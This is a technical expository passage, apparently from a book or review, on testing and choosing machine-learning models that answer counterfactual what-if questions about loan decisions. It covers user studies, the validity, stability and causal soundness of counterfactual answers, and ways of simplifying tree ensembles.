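A counterfactual explanation answers one what-if question, and people might learn from it how to answer others. Few researchers have checked whether people do. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 21% included any test with users.

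Their own experiment had 127 participants and a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five features, including the number of drinks and body weight. In training, participants predicted the app's output for 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each one. One group also saw counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units of alcohol instead of 5. Another group saw causes, for example that he was over the limit because he drank 5 units. A control group saw only a description of the output.

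All the participants then predicted outputs for new people without any help. The counterfactual group did better than the control group but no better than the group that saw causes. Its members were, however, more satisfied with their explanations and trusted them more. Participants found yes-or-no features, such as whether the person had eaten, easier to learn about than numerical ones. The features that matter most to our loan applicant, income and debt, are numerical.

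People might learn more from a range of values than from a single changed input. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in an experiment with 236 people and an AI system that predicted house prices. People saw either no explanation, importance scores for each feature, one counterfactual, or a counterfactual with a range for each feature.

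While the AI's prediction was visible, people who saw ranges estimated the true price better than those with no explanation. But when participants later guessed the AI's predictions for new houses, no group did better than any other. The people who had seen ranges were still more willing to let the AI decide when they had full information about the house. That was often sensible, because the AI tended to be more accurate than they were, but it does not show that they had learned how the AI would respond to a change.

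*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In the study, 28 people predicted how the language model GPT-4 would answer altered versions of yes-or-no questions. After they read the model's explanation of its answer to the original question, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers out of 700.

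Weld and Bansal describe a finding by Koehler that may help explain this. Merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true.

The choice of changes affected people's accuracy much more than the explanations did. Before reading an explanation, people correctly predicted the model's answer 82% of the time when the change replaced a word such as "all" with "some", but only 36% of the time when it contradicted an assumption in the question. An experimenter could therefore make the same model look predictable or unpredictable by choosing different changes.

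### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models to make the predictions instead. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the accuracy of two language models by about 15 and 31 percentage points on average, across a wider set of explanations than the people saw. On the questions that people also answered, a language model gave the same answer only about 60% of the time.

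Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models can predict another model's outputs well without learning anything about that model. The language models had to predict how a text classifier would label new texts. The classifier had mislabelled half of them, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, language models that were given only the task and the label names scored above 70%, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their answers.

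When the labels were replaced with names such as "Class 1", the best-scoring explanation only revealed which real label each name stood for, even though this gave no information about how the classifier worked. These experiments used fairly small language models without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

Stronger predictors do not always benefit from explanations, however. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models of varying strength, up to Claude Opus 4.8, to predict how other language models would respond to altered prompts. Ordinary explanations did not help any of the predictors. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

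A language model could answer what-if questions about the lender's four models by doing the arithmetic, so its score would give no evidence of whether a loan officer could foresee the answers.

### Testing one's own model

The lender could instead test its loan officers directly, using changes that are hard to guess. The table gives four such changes for the network.

| Original input | Changed input | Original decision | New decision |
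|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1) | (4, 1, 1) | refusal | approval |
| (4, 2, 1) | (7, 2, 1) | refusal | refusal |
| (6, 2, 1) | (7, 2, 1) | approval | refusal |
| (6, 2, 1) | (6, 1, 1) | approval | approval |

Someone who always repeats the original decision gets two of the four right. All four changes look favourable to the applicant, so common sense alone would suggest approval every time, which also gets two right. A full test needs many sets like this, with large and small changes in every row, because otherwise people might learn that large changes usually alter the decision.

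Even with balanced questions, loan officers may score above 50% without understanding the model. A randomly chosen group should therefore answer the same questions without seeing the model, so that the lender can compare the two groups' scores. Hase and Bansal, like *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compare the same people's predictions before and after an explanation. This requires fewer people, but seeing each question a second time may itself improve their answers.

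The test changes should not appear in the practice cases. Some should also be of a kind people have not practised, such as changes to two features at once or, for the lender's network, raises that take an applicant's income above 60,000.

All participants should see the correct original output, so that an early arithmetic mistake does not affect their what-if answer. They should also have the same time limit and be able to see the model throughout, since otherwise the test would also measure memory.

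To compare kinds of model fairly, the lender should build each in several sizes, so that their operation counts overlap. It should also use similar layouts, for example by writing every model as a worksheet or as a list of rules. If people still do worse on networks than on trees that take as many operations, the number of operations cannot be the reason. A separate test should use the models in the size and form that the lender would use in practice, because a network's size can make it hard to follow, and that difficulty matters even if size is the only cause.

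The lender needs about 1,200 answers for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 54% from guessing at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 140 if the true accuracy is 62%. If each person answers several questions, the lender needs more, because one person's answers tend to be right or wrong together.

If the output is a probability or text rather than a decision, people can describe the range of outputs they expect. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) scores such predictions by whether the actual output falls within the expected range. A very wide range will almost always contain the output, so the lender should also record the width of each range.

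All these experiments tested forward questions. Hase and Bansal chose them because predictions are easier to collect in large numbers than changes that people propose themselves. The reverse question is probably harder. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people were less accurate at producing a change than at predicting an output.

A lender can test whether loan officers foresee the answer by asking them to propose the smallest change that would get an applicant approved. It can then run the model to see whether each proposal works, and compare its size with the smallest change that an exact method finds. For our applicant and the lender's tree, an officer might suggest earning 30,000 more, which would work but is six times as large a change as paying off 5,000 of debt.

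## Checking an answer before anyone relies on it

An applicant may spend months acting on the answer to a what-if question, so the lender should check it before she starts. Validity is a sensible first check because it takes a single run of the model, and an invalid answer needs no further checks.

### Validity

An answer is valid if the model gives the wanted output for the changed input. The lender has to test the exact figures the applicant will receive on the model that will make the decision, so it should round them first. It should also recalculate any feature that depends on the changed ones, such as the debt-to-income ratio.

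A linear model's weights give its exact score for every input, so if an answer fails, the most likely causes are rounding and outdated ratios. With a tree, it helps to test values exactly at a threshold, since "at most 15,000" and "below 15,000" give different decisions for someone who owes 15,000. With an ensemble, a change may alter one tree's decision without altering the overall vote.

Wrong answers about a network usually come from a simpler model used in its place, such as the linear model that LIME fits to the network's outputs near an input. Suppose the lender samples incomes of 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000 and leaves our applicant's debt and default unchanged. The network's scores are −1.5, −0.5 and 1.5, and the line that fits them best reaches zero at an income of about 42,200. The network's real score at that income is −0.28, so she would still be refused.

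Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often methods return invalid answers for networks with two layers of 32 units. One method they tested searches a LIME approximation of the network. It answered every request, but only 72.8% of its answers on wine-quality data were valid for the network itself, compared with between 93% and 99.7% on three other datasets. Published scores can hide such failures when they count only valid answers. On the wine data, 93.1% of the method's valid answers remained valid after later changes to the network, but these covered only 67.8% of all requests.

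### Plausibility

A valid answer can still describe a case that could never occur. With a linear model, such an answer often includes a value outside its possible range. Someone who earns 20,000, owes 10,000 and has two defaults is 3.5 points short under the lender's linear model. The formula implies that he could make up the shortfall by cutting his debt to −13,300.

A tree's boxes extend into regions with no training data, where its output can be arbitrary. The lender's tree approves anyone with a default and a debt of at most 15,000, including people with no income. A network's output can be just as arbitrary for inputs unlike its training data.

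The lender can check an answer by looking in its records for people similar to the one the answer describes. A common measure, the local outlier factor, compares how tightly the data surrounds a point with how tightly it surrounds the point's neighbours. Values near 1 are normal. A changed input that is about five times as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs has a value of around 5, which is a reason to doubt the answer. The search for an answer can include this check from the start, although this can make the search much harder to compute.

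Altmeyer (2026) argues in his thesis, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, that a narrow focus on plausibility can lead people to trust untrustworthy models, and that explanations should first be faithful to how the model behaves. For example, a search restricted to realistic applicants would never reveal that the lender's tree approves people without any income. It seems sensible to run an unrestricted search as well, and to give applicants the realistic answers and the model's developers the unrestricted ones.

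### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give a wrong output, such as a photograph with changes too small to notice. Finding one means looking for a small change that switches the output, which is almost the same optimisation problem as answering the reverse question. Wachter and colleagues pointed this out in 2017 and saw it as an advantage, because fast search methods already existed. But they thought counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could better describe what realistic images look like.

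Linear models with many features are vulnerable too. If every feature moves by a small amount t in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by t times the sum of the absolute weights. That is 4.5t for the lender's model, but 10,000t for a model with 10,000 features whose weights are all 1 or −1.

Researchers disagree about what separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider them formally equivalent and argue that the difference lies in what the changes mean to people. A person can make sense of a fall in debt, but not of a slight change to hundreds of pixels. Browne and Swift conclude that explaining deep networks satisfactorily will require ways to interpret what the hidden layers represent.

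Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two differ formally in how strictly they must stay close to the original input and in how they relate to the true label. If our applicant would repay her loan after earning 5,000 more, the network's approval is correct. If she would not, the approval is wrong, and the change in income exploits an error in the network.

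Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare methods for finding counterfactual explanations with methods for finding adversarial examples. They identify conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

The true label is the clearest of these criteria, but a lender can rarely apply it, because the lender would have to know whether a changed applicant would repay. *Don't Explain Noise* (Forel, Parmentier and Vidal, 2022) suggests an easier test, which is whether the answer still holds when the model is retrained on the same data. The paper treats an answer that fails this test as equivalent to an adversarial example, because it reflects an accident of training.

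### Stability

The smallest change that alters a model's answer usually puts the input right at the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can reverse the new answer. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists four kinds of disturbance: small differences in the original input, small errors in carrying out the change, a switch to another equally good model, and an update to the model.

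Errors in carrying out the change are the easiest to analyse. When an answer lies close to a flat boundary, half of all small errors put the result on the wrong side. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022) reports similar rates in experiments on logistic regressions and neural networks, where small random errors made up to 50% of answers fail on average.

An answer at the corner of a tree's box can be less likely to hold when the inputs are slightly off. The lender's three-tree ensemble approves our applicant at an income of 50,000 and a debt of 10,000. If both figures are slightly off in random directions, she keeps both votes for approval only a quarter of the time.

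The effect of retraining is harder to foresee because retraining moves the decision boundary. Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, retrained boosted trees on German credit data after removing one person. Only 72.9% of the answers from feature tweaking remained valid, compared with 92.5% of those made by copying the nearest person with the wanted output.

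Retraining a random forest on the same data can change its decisions, because training involves random choices. Forel and colleagues used OCEAN to find the smallest input changes that would alter the decisions of 100-tree forests, then retrained each forest on the same data. Between 17% and 92% of the answers were still valid, depending on the dataset. Fewer than half were valid on five of the eight datasets, and using 400 trees did not improve the results.

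We can see why by treating each tree's vote as the flip of a biased coin. The smallest change that works typically gets just enough votes, about 50 out of 100. If each tree in a new forest votes yes with a probability of 50%, the new forest approves about half the time. The search also favours inputs that get more yes votes from this forest than they would from most others, which probably explains the results below half.

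To address this, Forel and colleagues require more votes than the forest itself does. By their formula, an answer needs about 57% of the votes in a forest of 100 trees, or about 53% in a forest of 400, to have a 90% chance of surviving. This worked on seven of the eight datasets. On the eighth, which had 57 numerical features, they also had to account for the fact that the current vote only estimates how new trees would vote. Requiring answers to be plausible, instead of requiring more votes, made the changes larger but not reliably more stable.

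For networks, Kostrzewa and Zięba tested each answer on 200 changed versions of the model. Some had new random starting weights, some had different training data or layers, and some had only slightly altered weights. The table shows the results on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit.

| How the method chooses an answer | Answers still valid | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (Wachter and colleagues) | 52.1% | 0.435 |
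| Nearest suitable person in the data | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| Sampling small changes to the weights (APΔS) | 94.7% | **0.363** |
| Agreement among 32 retrained networks (BetaRCE) | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| Guarantee for every small change to the weights (RNCE) | 99.2% | 0.948 |
| Stable scores at nearby inputs (RobX) | **100.0%** | 0.959 |

Most of the stable answers required about twice as much change as the gradient search's answers. A stricter version of RobX required three times as much, and its answers were no more stable on this dataset.

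APΔS did badly on breast cancer data, although it looks good here. On that data, 94% of its answers stayed valid after small changes to the weights, which its guarantee covers, but only 11% stayed valid after retraining from new starting weights. Small weight changes altered 0.95% of the networks' predictions on average, compared with 4.9% for retraining on a resampled dataset. A lender should therefore ask which kind of update a guarantee covers before relying on it.

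Dutta and colleagues designed RobX for boosted trees, whose scores can be high at one point and low right next to it. RobX samples inputs near the answer, averages their scores and subtracts the standard deviation. If half the nearby scores are 0.9 and half are 0.3, the result is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, whereas if all of them are 0.6, the result is 0.6. But RobX did not produce stable answers on the one random-forest dataset where Forel and colleagues tried it, so its success on small networks may not carry over to other models.

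### A safety margin with a guarantee

For linear models, Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, calculate the margin exactly. They consider all the lists of weights v whose training error is almost as low as that of the best list w, and approximate this set by an ellipsoid:

½ (v − w)ᵀ H (v − w) ≤ ε

H describes how quickly the error grows as the weights move away from w, and ε is the extra error we are willing to accept. Among all the models in this set, the lowest score for an input x is

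w·x − √(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x)

If this is at least 0, every model in the set approves x.

Suppose the lender's weights on income, debt and defaults could each move by up to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 if the other two stayed the same, and their effects on the training error simply add up. The amount to subtract is then

√((0.1 · income)² + (0.2 · debt)² + (0.3 · defaults)²)

At an income of 50,000, our applicant's score is 0, but under the least favourable model it is −0.71. To score at least 0 under every model, she needs an income of about 58,000, a raise of 18,000 instead of 10,000. If she changes only her debt, she has to pay off about 10,300 instead of 6,700. The margin increases the required change proportionally less for debt than for income, because reducing debt shrinks the effect of uncertainty in the debt weight, while raising income enlarges the effect of uncertainty in the income weight.

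The guarantee covers the ellipsoid, which only approximates the real set of accurate models for logistic regression. In a network, Turbal and colleagues keep the hidden layers fixed and apply the formula to the final layer, so the guarantee does not cover a network with new hidden layers. In tests with retrained networks on FICO credit data, all of their answers still held after every retraining, compared with 83% for a method that followed RobX, though their average change was 13% larger.

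Another advantage of linear models is that a small change in the starting input cannot produce a very different answer. Turbal and colleagues prove that if the applicant's original figures shift by some straight-line distance, the answer shifts by no more than that distance. They could not extend this proof to the inputs of a neural network.

Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change*, guard against any change in the weights up to a certain size, including changes that would make the model inaccurate. The income an applicant needs depends on how they measure that size. If the lender's weights can change by 0.1 in total, the worst case puts all of it on income, her largest feature, and she needs 55,600. If each weight can change by 0.1, she needs 58,900. For logistic regression, their method finds the best trade-off between the size of the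 applicant's change and the risk of refusal. For networks, it relies on a local linear approximation, and none of the methods they tested achieved full validity against the worst case.

A margin can also be too large. Under the lender's network, our applicant qualifies only at incomes from 45,000 to 67,500, so adding 25,000 to the minimum as a precaution would get her refused.

No margin protects an answer against every possible change of model. Dutta and colleagues prove that for any tree ensemble there is another that rejects all the answers found in a given dataset. They add that answers should not always stay valid, for example when the economy changes and the old advice has become wrong.

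The lender could instead keep a record of its answers and honour them after it updates the model. Dutta and colleagues object that this takes a lot of storage, and that two almost identical applicants could get different decisions because only one had received the advice. Storage seems a minor problem for a lender that already keeps loan records. The fairness objection is more serious, though breaking a promise to someone who has spent a year acting on it is also unfair.

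### Multiplicity

Even a stable answer may be one of many. For example, a raise of 5,000 and a debt payment of 5,000 are equally small changes under the lender's network, so our applicant may hear about one or the other depending on how the software breaks ties. A tree has one option for each leaf that leads to approval. In a linear model, minimising straight-line distance gives a unique answer if all the features are numerical, while minimising the sum of absolute changes can produce ties.

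Answers can differ much more between different models. Vidal and Ferry note that many models often have nearly the same accuracy but rely on different features, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. Suppose the lender's four models are equally accurate on its records. The table shows the results of testing one of the smallest changes under each model on the other three.

| Smallest change under | New input | Linear model | Tree | Ensemble | Network |
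|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | (4, 1.33, 1) | approval | approval | refusal | approval |
| Tree | (4, 1.5, 1) | refusal | approval | refusal | approval |
| Ensemble | (5, 1, 1) | approval | approval | approval | approval |
| Network | (4.5, 2, 1) | refusal | refusal | refusal | approval |

Only the ensemble's answer works under all four models, but it requires a total change of 2, four times what the network's answer requires. The other answers are still correct for the models they came from, but if the lender's choice of model was close to arbitrary, the advice based on that model was also close to arbitrary.

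A useful check is to train several models of similar accuracy and report how many of them would approve the applicant after the suggested change. The lender should also show applicants several options, since one change may be much easier for a particular person than another of the same size.

### Manipulation

The failures so far have been accidental, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) that a model's owner can also cause them deliberately. They trained networks for which common gradient searches found answers requiring similar amounts of change from two groups of people, so an auditor would conclude that the groups had equal recourse. But after a small, fixed adjustment to the favoured group's inputs, the same searches found answers requiring much less change. In one example, the adjustment included adding half a year to a man's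 age.

Across two datasets and four search methods, the cost fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 20.1. The largest drop was in a network that predicts violent crime in communities, where the average cost for the favoured group fell from 35.31 to 1.76. The network was 80.9% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

The trick relies on gradient searches returning larger changes than necessary. Slack and colleagues measured both the larger and the smaller changes from the original inputs, so the smaller ones were already available and the search missed them. An exact method would have found them.

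An auditor who has only a gradient search can test its answer by repeating the search from several slightly shifted inputs, measuring each answer's distance from the original input, and keeping the closest valid one. If that answer is much closer than the one found by starting from the original input, the first search failed, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Slack and colleagues tried three defences. Adding random noise to the starting point reduced the cost advantage to a factor of 1.2, but the manipulated network's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Searching over fewer features and using a smaller network also helped, but a network with a quarter of the parameters was considerably less accurate.

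They did not test linear models or trees. This trick should not work on either if the lender uses an exact search, which is fast for both. But the owner of a simple model can still influence the answers by choosing how to measure the difficulty of a change, or which of several equally easy changes to show.

### Causation

An answer can pass all these checks and still mislead the applicant, because it assumes that she can change some features without affecting the others. Verma and colleagues note that features are rarely independent. For instance, a person who gets a new degree is also older by the time she finishes it.

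Suppose people who get a raise tend to take on a larger mortgage, so that each extra 10,000 of income leads to 5,000 more debt. Under the lender's linear model, a raise of 10,000 adds 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 points instead of 1, so our applicant needs a raise of 40,000 instead of 10,000. Under the network, she needs a raise of 10,000 instead of 5,000.

So the simple answer was further from the truth for the linear model than for the network. Reading the weights did not help, because they show how the score depends on income and debt, not how income affects debt. Trees have the same problem. If our applicant owed 14,000, the lender's tree would approve her, but a raise of 10,000 would bring her debt to 19,000, and the tree would then refuse her. A transparent model may make it easier for an expert to notice an error, but it is no more likely than an opaque one to be right about the world.

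Recourse based on a causal model tries to account for these effects. A structural causal model has an equation for each feature that depends on others, such as

debt = 0.5 · income + u

where u stands for everything else that affects this person's debt. The calculation for our applicant has three steps:

1. Work out u from her current figures. She earns 40,000 and owes 20,000, so u is 0.
2. Change the feature she acts on. If her income rises to 80,000, the equation gives a debt of 40,000.
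3. Run the lender's model on the result. The linear model's score is 8 − 6 − 2 = 0, an approval.

The search now looks for the action that takes the least effort rather than the nearest input, and it counts only what she does herself. If she pays off debt, her income stays the same, because in the equation income affects debt, not the other way around. If she takes a raise and also refuses to borrow more, a raise of 10,000 is enough again.

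These answers assume that income affects debt, that the equations give this effect the right size and shape, and that u stays the same when her income changes. The lender's records may show that people with higher incomes owe more, but this could be because living in an expensive city raises both income and debt. In that case, a raise without a move would leave her debt unchanged, and 10,000 would be enough. The lender therefore can't tell from this correlation alone whether she needs a raise of 10,000 or 40,000.

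Artelt and colleagues note that the true causal model is often unknown, so people have to estimate it from data or ask experts to specify it. Answers from a causal method can also stop working when the model being explained is retrained. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) found that retraining on a corrected version of the German credit data invalidated some answers from a causal method as well as some from ordinary methods.

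Acting on the advice can change the data. Altmeyer found that minimising each person's effort neglects hidden burdens that recourse places on others. For example, if many applicants make the same minimal change, the next model will learn from a different population, and later applicants may face a different decision boundary.

A lender without a causal model it trusts can at least name the features that must not change, as Ustun and colleagues suggest. It could tell the applicant, "You would get the loan with an income of 50,000 if you still owe no more than 20,000 and have no further defaults." This is true of the linear model however income and debt affect each other, and it warns her not to take out the larger mortgage before she reapplies.

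## Choosing a model when what-if answers are required

A lender that expects what-if questions can choose its model based largely on who will work out the answers. If loan officers will do it on paper, the whole model has to fit on a page, and a small tree is the safest choice because people in the experiments were best at predicting the outputs of trees. If software will do it, the model can be larger, and the type of question matters more.

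One run of any model answers a forward question. For the reverse question, the lender has to decide whether it will tell applicants that no smaller change would work. If it promises only that a change works, it can use a fast search on any model and check each result. To promise the smallest change, it needs a model on which an exact search finishes in the time available, which may be seconds on a website or hours for a letter.

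| What the lender needs | Suitable models |
|---|---|
| Staff foresee the effect of a change on paper | linear models with a few features, trees with a few leaves |
| Software proves the smallest change while the applicant waits | also larger linear models and trees, and most forests of about 100 shallow trees and small networks |
| Software proves the smallest change overnight | also somewhat larger forests and networks, with some failures |
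| Software finds any change that works | any model, if the lender checks each answer |

The lender then fits the simplest suitable model and moves to a more complex one only if the accuracy is too low. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models and trees, with additive models as an intermediate step. It advises accepting more complexity only if the gain in accuracy is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

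Suppose two models disagree on 200 of 2,000 test applicants, and the complex model is right on 110 of them and the simple one on 90. This makes the complex model one percentage point more accurate. But if each disagreement were a coin toss, the gap between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √200, or about 14, so a gap of 20 could easily be due to chance. Even if the gap is real, it means only 100 more correct decisions per 10,000 applications. The lender has to weigh those against less reliable or slower what-if answers for everyone it turns down.

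### What simplicity costs in accuracy

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared seven kinds of simple classifier on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The explainable boosting machine, a kind of additive model, did slightly better than the rest, and naive Bayes, a basic probability model, did worse. The others, including logistic regression, small trees and a second kind of additive model, had largely overlapping scores. Attempts to predict the best classifier for a dataset from its size, noise and other properties mostly failed, so a lender has to try several on its own data.

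The results were clearer on 137 other datasets where the output was a number, such as a price. Additive models and short formulas found by computer search did best, and plain linear models were near the bottom.

Researchers disagree about whether it helps to search for the best possible small tree. Ordinary training picks one test at a time and never reconsiders it. Vidal and Ferry cite several studies in which optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new data. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ordinary trees were slightly more accurate and trained about 100 times faster, but the optimal trees were much smaller. The optimal method works only on yes-or-no features, so converting numbers to that form may have lost information. For what-if questions, the smaller tree is probably worth a slight loss of accuracy, because it has fewer leaves to check.

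That study did not include complex models. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores for both kinds on seven datasets, listed here under the paper's abbreviations. The scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each class, it combines two shares: how many of the model's predictions of that class are right, and how many of the class's members the model finds. It then averages the results over the classes.

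| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.799 | **0.815** | 0.796 |
| CH | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.747 | 0.750 | **0.751** |
| CR | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.657 | **0.716** | 0.693 |
| SB | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.947 | **0.957** | 0.945 |
| CO | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.838 | **0.942** | 0.870 |
| GE | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.596 | **0.638** | 0.632 |
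| CA | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.908 | **0.974** | 0.955 |

On the first four datasets, the better of the two simple models was within 0.04 of the best complex one. On CR, logistic regression beat both the random forest and the network. On the last three datasets, logistic regression performed very poorly, and the tree was between 0.04 and 0.19 behind the best complex model. A lender that tried only one kind of simple model could easily overestimate how much performance it would lose by using a simple model. On CH, for example, logistic regression was 0.15 behind the best model, but the tree was only 0.016 behind.

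Choosing a simpler model can reduce accuracy much more when there are many weak predictors. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) predicts household income from 15,000 variables in a survey of 4,000 people. A single small tree explained 28% of the variation in income among people not used in training, while 500 boosted trees explained 55%. A tree with a few leaves can use only a few of the variables, so it cannot add up many small effects.

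Additive models can add up small effects and may be the best compromise for many lenders. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) focused on these models, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes its results as strong evidence against the supposed conflict between accuracy and interpretability.

Among complex models, boosted trees are no longer the obvious choice. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets and found that recent neural networks matched or outperformed boosted trees. A lender that wants the most accurate model may therefore choose a network too large for an exact search.

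### The argument from many good models

One reason to expect a simple model to be accurate enough is the Rashomon effect, the existence of many different models with nearly the same accuracy. The nearly best models form a Rashomon set. For decision trees, researchers usually define it with a penalty λ for each leaf and a tolerance ε. A tree belongs to the set if

error + λ · leaves ≤ lowest value for any tree + ε

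Suppose λ is 0.01 and ε is 0.02. A tree with 4 leaves and an error of 30% has a value of 0.34, and one with 8 leaves and an error of 27% has a value of 0.35. If 0.34 is the lowest value for any tree, both are in the set.

*Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) states that simple models are most likely to match complex ones when a dataset has many nearly best models. This makes sense for loans, because whether someone repays depends partly on illness, divorce and other events that no application form records. No model can predict these events, so many models come about equally close to the best achievable accuracy, and some of them are likely to be simple.

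A large set also lets the lender choose, for example, a tree that relies on recent missed payments over an equally accurate one that relies on a permanent record of them. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that lists sparse trees from best to worst, so the lender can stop when it has enough candidates.

But the argument can fail because trees in the set are compared only with the best tree, so the set can be large even when every tree is poor. On the income survey, even if we found a thousand trees that each explained about 28% of the variation, none would be a good substitute for the boosted ensemble. Vidal and Ferry note that single trees are rarely competitive on complex tasks.

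The number of trees can also be misleading. Suppose one tree tests income and then debt, another tests debt and then income, and both approve only applicants who pass both tests. They make the same decision about everyone, so they give the same answer to every what-if question. McTavish and colleagues report that Rashomon sets often contain a large proportion of such duplicates.

One method for removing duplicate trees keeps a list of inputs on which each tree found so far gives a different pattern of decisions. If a new tree's pattern matches an earlier tree's, the program checks whether the two give the same decision on every possible input. If they do, it drops the new tree. Otherwise, it adds to the list an input on which their decisions differ. Any two trees that remain therefore give different decisions on at least one input.

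### Turning an ensemble into one tree

If only a complex model is accurate enough, the lender may still be able to simplify it. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) shows how to convert a random forest into a single tree that makes the same decision for every input.

Their method cuts each feature at every threshold in the forest, which divides the inputs into small boxes. A region needs no further tests if the forest gives all its boxes the same output. Otherwise, the method tries possible cuts and keeps the best:

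depth of region = 1 + the larger depth of its two parts

It stores the result for each region so that it never has to solve the same one twice.

The lender's three-tree ensemble, which needs two votes out of three, converts easily into a single tree. The new tree tests income and then debt. It approves an applicant who passes both tests, refuses one who fails both, and checks for past defaults if she passes only one. This tree has six leaves, as many as the three original trees together. The lender can find the smallest change that would get an applicant approved by checking the three approving leaves.

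Larger forests gain leaves when they are converted to a single equivalent tree. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer converted forests of ten trees, each with at most three levels of tests, on six datasets. The forests averaged about 51 leaves in total. Minimising depth gave equivalent trees with 567 leaves, and minimising the number of leaves gave trees with 227. On breast cancer data, even the trees built to minimise the number of leaves averaged 890, too many for a person to check.

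Many of those leaves cover inputs that never occur in the training data. Removing every split that had training examples on only one side reduced the average number of leaves from 567 to 33, while accuracy on new data fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%. On the FICO credit data, 16 leaves were enough to match the forest's accuracy of 69.7%.

However, the smaller tree may disagree with the forest where there was no training data, and what-if questions often concern such inputs. For example, changing an applicant's income may give a combination of income and debt that nobody in the records has. The lender can avoid this problem by using the smaller tree to make its decisions, since the what-if answers and the decisions then come from the same model.

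### Removing trees without changing decisions

A lender can also keep the ensemble but drop the trees it doesn't need. Emine, Forel and colleagues (2024) do this in *Free Lunch in the Forest* by alternating between two steps. Their program first reweights the trees, setting as many weights as possible to zero while matching the original decisions on a list of inputs. It then searches for any input on which the two ensembles disagree, using constraints like OCEAN's. If it finds one, it adds it to the list and repeats both steps. If none exists, the smaller ensemble has the same decision boundary, so every what-if answer about decisions stays the same.

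The tests used ensembles trained with AdaBoost, an early boosting method. On average across 11 datasets, the exact method cut 1,000 members to 79 without changing any decision. The best of three earlier methods, keeping the same number of members, agreed with the original ensemble on only about 86% of test inputs, and its accuracy was five points lower. The exact method can be slow, taking 24 minutes on the FICO data and more than seven hours on two other datasets.

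The FICO ensemble shrank from 1,000 members to 18, and the COMPAS ensemble to 13. FICO has 17 yes-or-no features and COMPAS has 12, so we would expect these sizes if each member tests one feature and one extra member supplies a constant. In that case, the 1,000-member ensemble was already a linear model, and the lender can read its what-if answers from the weights.

This method preserves decisions but not scores, so it doesn't suit a lender that sets interest rates from predicted probabilities. McTavish and colleagues preserve both by replacing each tree with its smallest equivalent, but this shrinks the ensemble less. They cut the number of leaves by more than 15% in many shallow AdaBoost ensembles.

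*PINE* (2026) guarantees the same decisions only for typical inputs, which lets it remove more trees. In a small example, it pruned 23% more trees than a method that covers every input. The lender sets the probability that a new applicant falls within the guarantee, say 95%. But that probability applies to applicants as they are, and a changed applicant may be much less typical, so the lender should check each changed input on the original ensemble.

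### Fitting an approximate tree

An approximate tree imitates a complex model's outputs but is not guaranteed to match them. It can be much smaller than an exact tree, which may stay large (*PACE*, 2026).

A tree fitted to imitate another model can differ seriously from it. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) fitted a tree with 100 leaves to a trained policy that chooses how to reconfigure a power grid. The tree picked the policy's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. That action was almost always among the tree's top three, but this doesn't help with a loan decision, which has only two options.

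The lender can still use such a tree to find changes to test on the real model, but not to prove that a change is the smallest.

### Training a network for better counterfactuals

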